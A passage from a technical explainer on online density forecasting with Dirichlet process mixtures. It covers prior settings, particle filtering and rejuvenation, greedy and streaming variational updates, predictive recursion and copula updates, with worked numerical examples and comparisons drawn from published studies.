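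Hedging gives the DP mixture a higher loss when one cluster is enough. If x₂ had also been 0, its log loss would have been 1.57, against 1.24 for the single-cluster forecaster. Walker, in *Bayesian nonparametric methods*, accepts that a model with more initial uncertainty needs more data to overcome it, but argues that this is no reason to understate the uncertainty. He points out that a Bayesian who uses a normal model has already given probability one to the density being normal.

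### What the prior settings do

The table shows how changing each setting alone affects the log loss for two possible outcomes at the second step of the example.

| Setting | Log loss if x₂ = 0 | Log loss if x₂ = 4 | Probability that 0 and 4 share a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.57 | 3.49 | 0.07 |
| α = 0.1 | 1.29 | 4.70 | 0.43 |
| α = 10 | 1.96 | 2.96 | 0.01 |
| Base variance 100 | 1.82 | 3.87 | 0.12 |
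| Kernel standard deviation 0.5 | 1.05 | 3.59 | under 0.000001 |
| Kernel standard deviation 2 | 2.02 | 2.93 | 0.44 |

A larger α protects against surprises and costs more when the data repeat themselves. Its direct effect fades as data accumulate.

Widening the base distribution G₀ spreads the new-cluster curve more thinly, so any particular new value becomes less plausible under it. With a base variance of 10,000, the probability that 0 and 4 share a cluster is 0.56, even though they are four kernel widths apart. A very vague base distribution therefore discourages new clusters, and the forecaster should match its spread to the range where cluster centres could plausibly lie.

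The base distribution also affects how many peaks the forecast has. Escobar and West (1995), in *Bayesian Density Estimation and Inference Using Mixtures*, simulated 82 observations from the prior with α = 1 and a kernel variance of 1, and counted the peaks in the resulting forecast. The prior probability of five or more peaks was 0.02 with a base variance of 25 and 0.37 with a base variance of 300. The wider base distribution put the clusters further apart but did not change the prior distribution of their number, which depends only on α and the number of observations.

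The mixture can make up for a kernel that is too narrow by combining many clusters into a wider shape, but it cannot make the forecast narrower than the kernel. For data from N(0, 1), a kernel with standard deviation 2 raises the log loss by at least 0.32 nats per observation, however much data arrives.

The usual solution is to include the variance in θ along with the mean. Escobar and West gave the pair a conjugate base distribution, in which the inverse variance is gamma distributed and the mean is normal given the variance. Averaging over both unknowns gives each cluster a Student-t curve, which has heavier tails than a normal curve, especially when the cluster is small. Because each cluster has its own variance, the forecast can be sharp where the data are tightly packed and smooth elsewhere.

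### Learning α from the data

Under the bare DP, the forecaster can learn α from K, the number of clusters. In a DP mixture the clusters are hidden, so the forecaster has to learn about α and the partition together. Escobar and West found a convenient way to do this with a gamma prior of shape a and rate b. Their simulation redraws α after each draw of the partition, in two steps:

1. Draw a number η from a Beta(α + 1, n) distribution, using the current α.
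2. Draw a new α from a gamma distribution with rate b − ln η. Its shape is a + K or a + K − 1, with odds of (a + K − 1) to n(b − ln η).

Suppose a = 2, b = 4, n = 82 and K = 7, and the current α is 1. The mean of η is 2/84. At that value, the rate is 7.74 and the odds of using the larger shape are about 1 to 79. The new α therefore almost always comes from a gamma distribution with shape 8 and rate 7.74, whose mean is 1.03.

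Their study used the velocities of 82 galaxies, which astronomers wanted to test for clumping. With α = 1, the posterior gave most support to between five and nine clusters. Raising α from 0.5 to 2 shifted this distribution noticeably towards more clusters but did not detectably change the predictive distribution. Learning α also left the predictive density much the same. They warn that datasets this small provide very little information about α. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to count clusters, but a forecaster can tolerate it because seven clusters and nine overlapping ones can produce nearly the same density.

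### Why exact updating soon becomes impossible

Under the bare DP, the forecaster sees which observations are equal and so knows the partition. Under a DP mixture, any partition could have produced the data, so the forecast sums over all of them. The number of partitions is called the Bell number.

| Observations | Partitions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 115,975 |
| 20 | about 5 × 10¹³ |
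| 25 | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that handled a billion partitions a second would need about 14 hours for 20 observations and about 147 years for 25.

Collecting terms reduces the number of curves, because many partitions contain the same cluster and each distinct cluster needs only one curve. But any non-empty subset of the observations could be a cluster, so the exact forecast after n observations still has 2ⁿ curves, counting the one for a new cluster. That gives the four curves in the example, 1,024 after 10 observations, and more than a million after 20, which an hourly forecaster would reach within the first day.

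With conjugacy, the integral within each cluster has a closed form, but the sum over partitions remains difficult. Practical forecasters approximate that sum, for instance by sampling partitions at random or by keeping only a few of them. According to Lijoi and colleagues, Escobar and West were the first to make DP mixtures usable in practice, with a sampling scheme that reassigns one observation at a time.

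The exact forecast is worth approximating because it has good long-run properties. According to theorems listed in *Laplace and skew-Laplace approximations for Dirichlet process mixture posterior density* (2026), the posterior for independent data from a fixed source concentrates around the true density under suitable conditions, and the rate is known for important classes of mixtures. In the two-factory example, a DP mixture with a kernel of the right width approaches two equal bumps at 10 and 50 hours. Its extra loss per part tends to zero, unlike that of the single normal curve.

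### Comparison with a kernel density estimate

The best-known way to smooth past data is simpler. A kernel density estimate places the same curve on every past observation and averages them:

p(x) = (1/n) × [N(x; x₁, h²) + … + N(x; xₙ, h²)],

where N(x; m, v) is the height at x of a normal curve with mean m and variance v, and h is the bandwidth. Escobar and West note the close relationship between this formula and their own forecast given the cluster parameters, which also has one normal curve per observation. The DP mixture pulls each curve towards the centre of its cluster and can give different clusters different widths. It also pulls the whole density towards the prior forecast, with weight α/(α + n).

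That last term matters most for outliers. After the observations 0 and 4, suppose the next value is 10. A kernel density estimate with h = 1 has a log loss of 19.6, while the DP mixture in the example has a log loss of 8.2. Nearly all of the mixture's density at 10 comes from the new-cluster curve. After 1,000 observations, that curve would have a weight of only 1/1,001, but the small weight would add just 6.9 nats to the loss the curve would have on its own.

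In October 2026, *Dirichlet Process Mixtures within Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* (Alejandre, Larrañaga and Bielza) compared the two methods on a large scale. A Bayesian network splits the joint distribution of many variables into a conditional distribution for each variable, given a few others. In a semiparametric network, some of these conditionals are linear with normal errors and others have a flexible shape. The flexible ones are usually kernel density estimates, which the paper replaced with DP mixtures.

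Their synthetic tests covered 60 scenarios, combining networks of 5, 10 and 15 variables, four kinds of density, and training samples of between 200 and 100,000 observations. In each scenario they drew 50 pairs of training and test sets and gave every method the correct network structure. They measured error as the difference between a method's log likelihood on 10,000 test points and that of the true distribution. They compared DP mixtures, fitted with three approximate algorithms, with three other network models and two kernel methods, one using a quick rule for the bandwidth and the other choosing it by cross-validation. The DP mixtures had the smallest median error in 59 scenarios. In the remaining one, a five-variable network with 200 observations, the cross-validated kernel estimate had an error of 3,623 and the best DP mixture 6,432.

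The difference in computing time was larger. A kernel density estimate evaluates one curve per training observation, while two of the three algorithms capped the DP mixture at 20 curves. With 10 variables and 100,000 training observations, the average times in seconds were as follows.

| Method | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| DP mixture, basic algorithm | 30.4 | 0.010 |
| Kernel estimate, quick rule | 0.018 | 2.64 |
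| Kernel estimate, cross-validated | 3,900 | 17.2 |

The DP mixture trains much more slowly than the quick kernel rule but about a hundred times faster than the accurate one. Across the scenarios, it predicted roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than the alternatives.

Part of the accuracy came from the network, since a single DP mixture fitted to all the variables at once did worse than the network version in every scenario. The study found little benefit from learning α. The basic algorithm fixed α at 0.05, and a variant that gave it a gamma prior was not the best method in any of the 60 scenarios, though its errors were often close to the basic algorithm's.

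The results on real data were more even. Alejandre and colleagues used 12 public datasets, with between 214 and 50,000 rows, and also learned the network structure. The DP mixtures did better on most of them. The cross-validated kernel estimate needed too much computation to run on the two largest datasets, but it had the higher test log likelihood on four of the other ten. Those four had between 908 and 5,546 rows. The kernel estimate's results varied much more from one test fold to another.

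These were all batch comparisons, in which each method was trained once on a fixed dataset. An online forecaster has to update after every observation. Kernel density estimates have an advantage here because each update only adds a curve, whereas updating a DP mixture requires assigning the observation to a cluster, at least approximately.

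## How can a DP mixture forecast be updated as each observation arrives?

The exact forecast of a DP mixture averages over all partitions of the data, which soon become too many to list. Online forecasting therefore needs an approximation that can be updated with little computation after each observation. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a random sample of partitions and adds each new observation to every one of them. Single-pass methods keep one set of clusters and do not revisit old data, which makes them much faster but usually less accurate.

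### The cost of starting again

For a fixed dataset, the usual approximation is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a simulation that moves at random among the possible partitions and, in the long run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Escobar and West's MCMC scheme takes one observation out of its cluster, draws a new cluster for it given all the other assignments, and moves on to the next observation. One pass through the data is called a sweep. The forecast is the average of the predictive densities over many sweeps.

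A new observation changes the probabilities of all the earlier cluster assignments. Carvalho, Lopes and colleagues (2010) point out in *Particle Learning for General Mixtures* that the MCMC chain therefore has to run again each time one arrives. With 10,000 observations in 10 clusters, a run of 1,000 sweeps requires about 110 million density evaluations to produce a single forecast. Starting each chain where the last one stopped reduces the number of sweeps needed, but every sweep still visits every observation.

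### One step of a particle filter

Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, uses N particles to represent uncertainty about how the data are clustered. Each particle holds one partition of the data so far, stored as a few statistics for each cluster. If the kernel is normal with known variance, the count and sum of a cluster's members are enough to determine its predictive density. If the variance is unknown, the particle must also store the sum of squares.

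In Carvalho and colleagues' version, called particle learning, the forecaster handles a new observation as follows:

1. Compute each particle's predictive density at the new value. This is the sum of its cluster curves and the new-cluster curve, weighted by the restaurant probabilities.
2. Give each particle a weight proportional to that density.
3. Resample, which means drawing N particles with replacement in proportion to their weights.
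4. In each resampled particle, draw a cluster for the observation. The probability of an existing cluster is proportional to its size times its curve's density at the new value. For a new cluster, α replaces the size.
5. Add the observation to the statistics of the chosen cluster.

The earlier example has kernel N(θ, 1), base distribution N(0, 9), α = 1 and the observations 0 and 4. The exact probability that the two observations share a cluster is 0.07, so suppose that they share a cluster in 7 of 100 particles and are in separate clusters in the other 93. The third observation is also 4.

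| | Particles with {0} and {4} | Particles with {0, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| Number before | 93 | 7 |
| Predictive density at 4 | 0.113 | 0.068 |
| Expected number after resampling | 95.7 | 4.3 |
| Assignment of the new 4 | {4}: 0.82, {0}: 0.01, new: 0.17 | {0, 4}: 0.72, new: 0.28 |

In a particle where the new value, 4, joins the cluster {4}, that cluster's count rises from 1 to 2 and its sum from 4 to 8. Its predictive density for the next observation changes from N(3.6, 1.9) to N(3.79, 1.47).

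The forecaster's prediction for the third value is the average of the particles' predictive densities. At 4, this average is 0.93 × 0.113 + 0.07 × 0.068 = 0.110, which matches the exact answer because the particles are in the right proportions. If chance had produced 10 particles with {0, 4} instead of 7, the average would have been 0.108.

By the chain rule, the product of these averages over time estimates the marginal likelihood. In the example, the three forecast densities are 0.126, 0.0305 and 0.110, so their product is 0.00042 and the cumulative log loss is 7.77 nats. Carvalho and colleagues recommend the running product for comparing models because the marginal likelihood is hard to obtain from MCMC output. The cumulative log loss is the exact score of the particle filter's forecasts, but only an estimate of the score the exact DP mixture would have received.

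Each particle can also carry its own value of α and redraw it after each observation with Escobar and West's two-step method.

### Resampling before or after the assignment

Earlier filters assigned the new observation first and resampled later. In one such filter, from *Bayesian Inference for Linear Dynamic Models with Dirichlet Process Mixtures* by Caron, Davy and colleagues, each particle draws the observation's cluster from the restaurant process without using the observation's value. The filter then multiplies the particle's weight by the density that the chosen cluster gives to the observation. It resamples only when the effective sample size, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls below a threshold. The effective sample size is N when all N particles have equal weight and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.

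Drawing the cluster without using the new observation wastes particles. In the example, about 31 of the 93 particles with separate clusters would put the new 4 in the cluster {0}, where its density is only 0.004. The effective sample size would fall from 100 to about 48, compared with 99 under the weights of particle learning. Caron and colleagues still drew the cluster this way because those weights had no closed form in their model, where the mixture describes the noise in a hidden process.

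MacEachern, Clyde and Liu's 1999 filter already used the observation when drawing the cluster. Carvalho and colleagues say that its calculations match theirs, apart from the order of the steps and the information stored. The order matters because copies of a particle made after the assignment all have the new observation in the same cluster, whereas copies made beforehand can each draw a different one. In a test on a mixture of Poisson distributions, Carvalho and colleagues repeatedly estimated the Bayes factor between three and four components on the same data. The two methods agreed on average, but the older filter's estimates varied much more.

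Their main test used DP mixtures of normal curves in 2, 5, 10 and 25 dimensions, with 500 observations per dimension. They ran 500 particles and an MCMC run of similar length ten times each, with the data in random order, and scored both by the log predictive density of 100 held-out points. MCMC was consistently better, but the gap did not widen significantly with more dimensions and data. In 25 dimensions, with 12,500 observations, an update took about 10 seconds on a 2010 desktop computer, which is fast enough for hourly data but too slow for data that arrive every second.

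### Path degeneracy

Each time the forecaster resamples, some particles disappear and others are copied several times. After enough steps, all the remaining particles descend from a few early ones and so contain the same early clusters, a problem called path degeneracy. The particles may still differ in where they put the latest observations, but they no longer represent uncertainty about where the older ones belong.

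Carvalho and colleagues argued that particle learning avoids the problem because it stores only cluster statistics and does not try to approximate the full list of assignments. Chopin, Iacobucci and colleagues (2010), in *On Particle Learning*, replied that the statistics are sums over the same history, so they degenerate too. In their simplest example, the hidden values are independent standard normal draws, unrelated to any data, and the statistic is their average. The correct distribution of this average after t steps is N(0, 1/t). With 10,000 particles, the simulated distribution was already badly wrong at t = 500. Their formula for the variance of the particle average implies that the 10,000 particles are equivalent to about 40 independent draws at t = 500 and about 5 at t = 5,000.

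In that example, increasing the number of particles in proportion to the number of observations is enough to prevent this. For a model in which the hidden value follows a random walk, two of the authors calculated that the error of such an average grows exponentially. They conjecture that the same happens in many models, but have no proof for mixtures.

They also tested mixtures of four and five Poisson distributions, using 250 simulated datasets of 10,000 observations each and 10,000 particles. They used the same formula to estimate the marginal likelihood from the particles and from an MCMC run. The two estimates agreed at 100 and 1,000 observations but always began to diverge between 5,000 and 10,000. The running product of forecast densities was biased from the start, which they attribute to a separate cause. The inventors of particle learning replied that the product and MCMC gave similar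 results. Chopin and colleagues note that this reply relied on an example with 100 observations, too few to show the problem.

These tests concern the posterior and the marginal likelihood, and a degenerate filter can still forecast well. If the clusters lie far apart, nearly all the particles should contain the same early clusters anyway, so losing the alternatives does little harm. The risk is greater when clusters overlap, because an early mistake in dividing them then persists in every particle.

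### Rejuvenation

The standard repair is rejuvenation, which runs a few MCMC sweeps inside each particle after resampling so that identical copies move apart and old assignments can change. The sweeps require the old data, and each one takes longer as the history grows.

*Online Bayesian Inference for a Dirichlet Process Mixture of Binary Logit Models* (Watanabe, Choudhury and Hess, 2026) tests a particle algorithm for yes-or-no choices, such as whether someone drove a car on a trip. The probability of a yes depends on coefficients that observations in the same cluster share. This kernel has no conjugate prior, so the algorithm adds a random variable to each observation. The posterior of the coefficients is normal given these variables, which lets each particle keep running totals. The algorithm resamples and rejuvenates the particles when the effective sample size falls below half the number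 of particles.

They simulated 20 datasets of 3,000 observations and compared the final posterior with that of a long MCMC run. The error is the average distance probability must move to turn one posterior for a coefficient into the other. For scale, most of the posterior for the coefficients lay between about −6 and 6. The baseline used 1,000 particles and five sweeps over the whole history, and each of the other rows changes one setting.

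| Setting | Total time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57 | 0.114 |
| No rejuvenation | 11 | 0.466 |
| One sweep | 20 | 0.207 |
| Ten sweeps | 103 | 0.091 |
| Sweeps over a random quarter of the history | 22 | 0.273 |
| 500 particles | 30 | 0.147 |
| 5,000 particles | 271 | 0.065 |

A single sweep more than halved the error. One sweep over the whole history was more accurate than five sweeps over a quarter of it and took about the same time. The baseline rejuvenated only about 32 times in 3,000 observations, but these rejuvenations took most of the running time, and the last one took nearly 6 seconds.

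The forecasts hardly changed. On 500 new observations, the average log loss was between 0.6798 and 0.6801 under every setting, including the one without rejuvenation, and 0.6798 under MCMC. This is weak evidence that a forecaster can skip rejuvenation, because the outcomes were almost unpredictable. Always forecasting 50% would have given a log loss of 0.6931. A continuous outcome can provide more information about the clusters, so errors in the posterior could harm the forecasts more in that case.

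Watanabe and colleagues then processed 2,502 trips, by car and other means, that 32 people in a Japanese district had recorded by smartphone. With 5,000 particles and one sweep per rejuvenation, processing the whole sequence took 217 seconds on a laptop. A single MCMC run on the full data took 498 seconds and was more accurate, with an error of 0.023 against 0.091. Watanabe and colleagues warn against reading these times as a general speed advantage for the particle method. But an online forecaster needs a posterior after every trip, and rerunning MCMC each time would take about a week in total if its running time is proportional to the number of trips.

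The algorithm can report a provisional posterior as soon as it has absorbed a trip, and rejuvenate afterwards. The provisional posterior was ready in about 0.03 seconds for the four trips examined. About 20 trips per run would have cut the effective sample size by half or more, so the algorithm absorbed them gradually, which took at most 0.4 seconds. A forecaster with hourly data could rejuvenate between observations.

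The order of the trips also affected the error, which was 0.091 in chronological order and between 0.045 and 0.058 in three random orders. The exact posterior does not depend on the order, so the difference comes from the approximation.

### Greedy assignment

The method that needs the least computation keeps a single partition. Wang and Dunson's sequential updating and greedy search (2011) computes the same cluster probabilities as a particle does in step 4, then puts the observation in the most probable cluster instead of drawing one at random. With K clusters, each observation requires K + 1 curve evaluations and one update of a cluster's statistics.

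The greedy rule treats each cluster assignment as certain, even when the probabilities are nearly tied. In the example, if the first observation is 0 and the second is 2, the probability that they share a cluster is 0.494, so the rule opens a new cluster and from then on treats the two as certainly separate. The forecaster keeps both clusters even if later data show that everything between 0 and 2 belongs to one group. Had the second observation been 1.9, the rule would have put the two in the same cluster.

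The result therefore depends on the order of the data. According to notes by the machine-learning researcher Rylan Schaeffer, Wang and Dunson advised averaging over random orderings and did not intend the algorithm for online use. A forecaster can't include observations that have yet to arrive in those orderings.

### Streaming variational methods

A variational method replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. *Online Learning of Nonparametric Mixture Models via Sequential Variational Approximation* (Lin, 2013) applies this idea to DP mixtures one observation at a time, using each approximate posterior as the prior for the next observation. Lin reports that, with a single pass through the data, the method ran orders of magnitude faster than earlier algorithms.

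Tank, Foti and Fox (2014), in *Streaming Variational Inference for Bayesian Nonparametric Mixture Models*, derived a more general algorithm that reduces to Lin's for a DP. Their simpler family treats every observation's assignment and every cluster's parameter as independent. Each new observation belongs partly to every cluster. Its share in an existing cluster is proportional to the sum of that cluster's past shares, multiplied by the cluster's density at the new value, and its share in a new cluster is proportional to α times the density of the new-cluster curve at that value. The algorithm then updates each cluster as if it had received that fraction of an observation.

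After observations of 0 and 4, the second has a share of 0.07 in the first cluster and 0.93 in a new one. The clusters' total shares are now 1.07 and 0.93, and their centres are at 0.24 and 3.57. If the third value is 4, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Forecast density at 4 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.110 | 2.21 |
| Greedy | 0.113 | 2.18 |
| Variational | 0.105 | 2.25 |

The greedy forecaster does better here because its all-or-nothing assignments happened to suit the data. Neither approximation keeps the dependence between cluster assignments. In the exact posterior, the two observations either share one central cluster or belong to two separate ones. The variational method blends these possibilities by moving each cluster centre slightly.

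Every observation has some probability of belonging to a new cluster, so the algorithm opens one only when that probability exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold makes the algorithm faster but less accurate. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lin's paper worried, in published comments, that the results would depend on the threshold. Tank and colleagues also merge clusters that explain similar observations, which removes some of the duplicates that an unlucky data order creates.

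The work per observation is proportional to the number of clusters, as in the greedy method. The table compares the methods for 10,000 past observations and 10 clusters.

| Method | Curve evaluations for one new observation |
|---|---|
| MCMC, 1,000 sweeps | 110 million |
| Particle filter, 1,000 particles | 11,000 |
| One rejuvenation sweep in all 1,000 particles | 110 million more |
| Greedy or streaming variational | 11 |

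Tank and colleagues measured the accuracy lost by streaming on 3,430 blog posts, which they clustered by word counts after holding out a fifth for testing. With a DP prior, one streaming pass gave a log predictive likelihood of −346,023, against −342,164 for MCMC with 215 passes, a gap of between five and six nats per test post. MCMC needed about three passes to match the single streaming pass. A version that revises earlier shares reached −342,535 after fifty passes, closing about 90% of the gap, so most of the loss came from never revisiting old assignments. That version must store the shares of every observation, so it suits a fixed dataset better than an endless stream.

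Tank and colleagues also tried a prior that, like the Pitman–Yor process, lets the number of clusters grow faster than logarithmically. It improved the single-pass result on the blog posts by 435 nats. It also gave better forecasts than the DP on 266,000 *New York Times* articles, a collection too large for their MCMC sampler.

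## Can the forecast be updated directly, without tracking clusters?

The forecast can be updated directly, but only approximately. A simple formula gives the exact change that the first observation makes to a DP mixture's forecast, and two families of methods reuse that formula for every later observation. Predictive recursion applies it to the mixing distribution, and copula updates apply it to the forecast density itself. Both store a single curve instead of a set of clusters and use no random sampling, but their forecasts depend on the order of the data.

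### Predictive recursion

Michael Newton and collaborators developed predictive recursion in the late 1990s. Martin (2018) says in *On nonparametric estimation of a mixing density via the predictive recursion algorithm* that its purpose is to approximate the posterior mean of the mixing distribution G in a DP mixture quickly, without MCMC. A forecaster needs only this mean, because the predictive density is the kernel averaged over it.

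The recursion starts from a base distribution with density g₀ and a list of weights w₁, w₂, … between 0 and 1. When xₙ arrives, the new estimate is

gₙ(θ) = (1 − wₙ) gₙ₋₁(θ) + wₙ × gₙ₋₁(θ) k(xₙ | θ) / pₙ₋₁(xₙ).

The last term is Bayes' rule for one observation, with the previous estimate gₙ₋₁ as the prior. Its denominator is the kernel averaged over gₙ₋₁, which is also the density the forecaster gave to xₙ, so the update already computes the number needed for the log loss.

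*Fast Semiparametric Density Regression with Weight-localized Predictive Recursion* (Lin and Tokdar, 2026) explains the rule as a chain of DP mixtures, each fitted to one observation. At step n, the forecaster pretends that G follows a DP with base distribution Gₙ₋₁ and concentration (1 − wₙ)/wₙ, and that xₙ is the only observation. The posterior mean of G is then exactly Gₙ. With the standard choice wₙ = 1/(α + n), the concentration is α + n − 1, so Gₙ₋₁ gets as much weight as the original prior and all the earlier data together.

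Only the first step gives the true DP mixture's answer. Fortini and Petrone (2019), in *Quasi-Bayes properties of a procedure for sequential learning in mixture models*, locate the difference by writing both estimates as averages over the hidden parameters θ₁, …, θₙ:

exact mean of G = (αG₀ + sum over i of P(θᵢ | x₁, …, xₙ)) / (α + n),

predictive recursion = (αG₀ + sum over i of P(θᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ)) / (α + n).

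Predictive recursion computes a distribution for each θᵢ when xᵢ arrives and, unlike the exact forecaster, does not revise it as later data arrive.

In the running example, with kernel N(θ, 1), base distribution N(0, 9), α = 1 and the observations 0 and 4, the recursion's forecast is close to the exact one. Both are averages of three curves with weight 1/3 each, and the curves from the prior and for the second observation are the same in both. For the first observation, the recursion keeps N(0, 1.9), while the exact curve is shifted slightly towards 4 because 0 and 4 have a 0.07 chance of sharing a cluster. At 4, the recursion's density is 0.108 and the exact density is 0.110.

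Each update on a grid of m values of θ takes about m kernel evaluations. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) notes that this work does not grow with the number of past observations. A grid of 200 points needs about 200 evaluations per observation, compared with 11,000 for the particle filter with 1,000 particles and 10 clusters. If θ includes both a mean and a variance, the same resolution requires 40,000 points, and each further parameter multiplies that number by 200.

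### A Bayesian update as a copula

The mixing distribution serves only to produce the forecast, so updating the forecast without it would be convenient. Hahn, Martin and Walker (2016) showed in *On recursive Bayesian predictive distributions* that every Bayesian update for exchangeable continuous data has a form that allows this.

The forecast after xₙ is a conditional density, so it equals the joint forecast density of two successive observations, evaluated at xₙ and x, divided by the density at xₙ. Dividing by the old forecast for x gives

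pₙ(x) / pₙ₋₁(x) = pₙ₋₁(xₙ, x) / (pₙ₋₁(xₙ) pₙ₋₁(x)).

If the two observations were independent under the forecast, the right-hand side would be 1 and the forecast would not change. The ratio therefore measures only the dependence between them. Now replace each value by its PIT value, u = Pₙ₋₁(x) and v = Pₙ₋₁(xₙ), where Pₙ₋₁ is the cumulative distribution function of the old forecast. Each PIT value is uniform under the forecast, and the ratio is their joint density. A joint distribution with uniform margins is a copula, so

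pₙ(x) = pₙ₋₁(x) × cₙ(Pₙ₋₁(x), Pₙ₋₁(xₙ)),

where cₙ is a copula density. Each Bayesian model has its own sequence of copulas, which approaches independence as the data accumulate and each observation matters less.

For the normal model with unknown mean, the copula is Gaussian, and its correlation falls with each observation. With a kernel variance of 1 and a prior variance of 9, the correlation is 0.9 for the first observation, 0.47 for the second and 0.32 for the third. For the add-alpha rule, Hahn and colleagues found that the copula is a mixture of independence, with weight 1 − 1/(n + α₀), and perfect dependence, with weight 1/(n + α₀).

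A DP mixture of normal curves combines these cases at its first step. The first two observations share a cluster with probability 1/(α + 1). If they do, their copula is the normal one, with correlation ρ equal to the base variance divided by the sum of the base and kernel variances. If they don't, they are independent. Hence

p₁(x) = (1 − w₁) p₀(x) + w₁ p₀(x) c(P₀(x), P₀(x₁)), with w₁ = 1/(α + 1),

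where c is the normal copula density with correlation ρ. If a and b are the standard normal quantiles of u and v, then

c(u, v) = (1 − ρ²)^(−½) × exp(−[ρ²(a² + b²) − 2ρab] / [2(1 − ρ²)]).

Later steps have copulas too, but their formulas involve all the partitions of the past data. Hahn and colleagues proposed to reuse the first formula instead:

pₙ(x) = (1 − wₙ) pₙ₋₁(x) + wₙ pₙ₋₁(x) c(Pₙ₋₁(x), Pₙ₋₁(xₙ)).

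Here ρ stays fixed and the weight wₙ falls towards zero. The copula term is a bump near xₙ, with a width of roughly √(1 − ρ²) on the scale where the current forecast is standard normal, so ρ controls its width, as a bandwidth does for a kernel. As ρ approaches 1, the bump narrows to a point mass and the rule becomes the bare DP update. The initial forecast p₀ can be any density and need not be derived from a base distribution.

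### The example again

In the running example, ρ is 9/10. After the first observation, 0, the forecast changes from N(0, 10) to ½ N(0, 1.9) + ½ N(0, 10). This update is exact.

Under this forecast, the second observation, 4, has density 0.0305 and a PIT value of 0.948, whose normal quantile is 1.62. The copula density at (0.948, 0.948) is 7.98, so the bump has height 0.0305 × 7.98 = 0.243 at 4. The middle two thirds of its probability lies between about 2.2 and 5.0, and the exact forecaster's curve for a new cluster at 4 lies in the same range.

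The result now depends on the weight. Hahn and colleagues took wₙ to be roughly 1/n. Fong and colleagues later recommended

wₙ = (2 − 1/n)/(n + 1),

which equals ½ at both of the first two steps and is nearly twice 1/(n + 1) when n is large. They obtained it from the DP mixture by assuming that every past observation sits in a cluster of its own. With this weight, the density at 4 is ½ × 0.0305 + ½ × 0.243 = 0.137, well above the exact 0.110. With w₂ = 1/3, it is 0.101.

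Reversing the two observations changes every answer except the exact one.

| Method | Density at 4 after 0, then 4 | Density at 4 after 4, then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact DP mixture | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Predictive recursion, w₂ = 1/3 | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Copula update, w₂ = 1/3 | 0.101 | 0.113 |
| Copula update, w₂ = 1/2 | 0.137 | 0.087 |

The larger weight makes the order of the data matter more because it gives recent observations more influence. After 1,000 observations, the latest 500 carry about three quarters of the total weight under Fong and colleagues' formula, compared with half under 1/(n + 1). The larger weight also shrinks the initial forecast's share faster. With weight 1/(n + 1), p₀ keeps the same share as in a DP mixture with α = 1, which adds 6.9 nats to the loss on a far outlier after 1,000 observations. With the larger weight, the share is about 2.4 in a million, which adds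 12.9 nats.

### What survives the loss of exchangeability

Both recursions violate one of the two conditions for exchangeability, because their forecasts depend on the order of past observations. They satisfy the other condition, that the joint forecast for the next two observations is symmetric.

Copula updates also satisfy the martingale condition. If a forecaster draws the next observation from its own forecast and updates on it, the updated forecast, averaged over all possible draws, equals the current forecast. This holds because the PIT value of the simulated observation is uniform and a copula density averages to 1 over a uniform argument. Hahn and colleagues had written that their recursion sacrifices this property. Fong and colleagues proved that it does not, and that one-step densities satisfy the condition exactly when a sequence of copulas links them.

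So the forecast for the observation a hundred steps ahead is the same as the forecast for the next one. Probabilists call a sequence with this property conditionally identically distributed. Every exchangeable sequence has the property, but the reverse is false.

Fortini and Petrone used this to answer the criticism that predictive recursion is an algorithm with no model behind it. They showed that data generated from its forecasts are asymptotically exchangeable, meaning that far enough along the sequence, the order of the observations hardly matters and they behave like independent draws from one random mixture density. They call such a procedure quasi-Bayes. The implied prior on the mixing distribution is not a Dirichlet process (DP). Under fairly mild conditions it generates smooth mixing distributions, whereas a DP always generates discrete ones. In a simulation with α = 5, the prior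 distribution of the probability assigned to values below 0 was clearly different under the recursion than under a DP.

This result concerns future data drawn from the forecaster's own predictions. The forecast still depends on the order in which the actual data came, especially the order of the early observations, when each weight is large. Fortini and Petrone point out that anyone who uses the recursion implicitly assumes that the data are somewhat nonstationary at first and settle down later.

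The usual remedy is to run the recursion on several random orderings and average the results. Fong and colleagues found ten orderings sufficient. In the example, averaging the two orders under the larger weight gives 0.112, close to the exact value. *Permutation-based uncertainty quantification about a mixing distribution* (2019) also uses the variation between orderings to measure uncertainty. This remedy requires a lot of computation for an online forecaster, because inserting a new observation at a random position in an old ordering means repeating every update after that position.

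Hahn and colleagues proved that, for independent data from a stable source, the forecast converges to the true density whatever the order of the observations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is the forecaster's expected extra log loss on the next observation, tends to zero. The true density must be continuous with suitable tails, the initial forecast p₀ must cover the true density's whole range, and the weights must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the forecast move as far from p₀ as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares makes the random fluctuations die out. Both weight formulas meet the conditions on the sums.

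### Measured accuracy

Hahn and colleagues tested the copula update on 500 datasets of 50 observations, each drawn from a mixture of two Student-t distributions. They scored quantile forecasts with the check loss. For the tenth percentile, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the outcome falls below the forecast and 0.1 per unit when it falls above. The true distribution's percentile has the lowest expected loss, and they reported differences in loss as a percentage of that minimum.

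The average difference between the copula update and a DP mixture fitted by MCMC to the whole dataset was zero, to the nearest percent, at every quantile from the tenth to the ninetieth percentile. At the first percentile, the copula update did better by 26% on average, but the median difference was zero, so the gain came from a minority of datasets. Hahn and colleagues could not explain the gain.

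Their sequential test is closer to online forecasting. After four warm-up observations, each method made 46 forecasts of the tenth percentile of the next value, updating after each outcome. MCMC was too slow for this test, so the DP mixture was fitted by particle learning with 200 particles. The kernel density estimate recomputed its bandwidth at every step.

| Rival | Average difference in loss | Median difference | Datasets where the copula update won |
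|---|---|---|---|
| DP mixture, particle learning | −4.6% | −4.3% | 77% |
| Kernel density estimate | −1.9% | −1.5% | 64% |

These gains are modest, and they come from short sequences. The test covers one quantile instead of the whole density, and the particle method used its software's default settings. Hahn and colleagues claim only that their method is broadly competitive, and warn that with so few observations the choice of prior affects the results.

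Fong and colleagues extended the update to several variables by multiplying one copula density per variable, each computed from that variable's distribution given the variables before it. They trained on half of each of four public datasets and measured the average log loss on the other half, over ten random splits.

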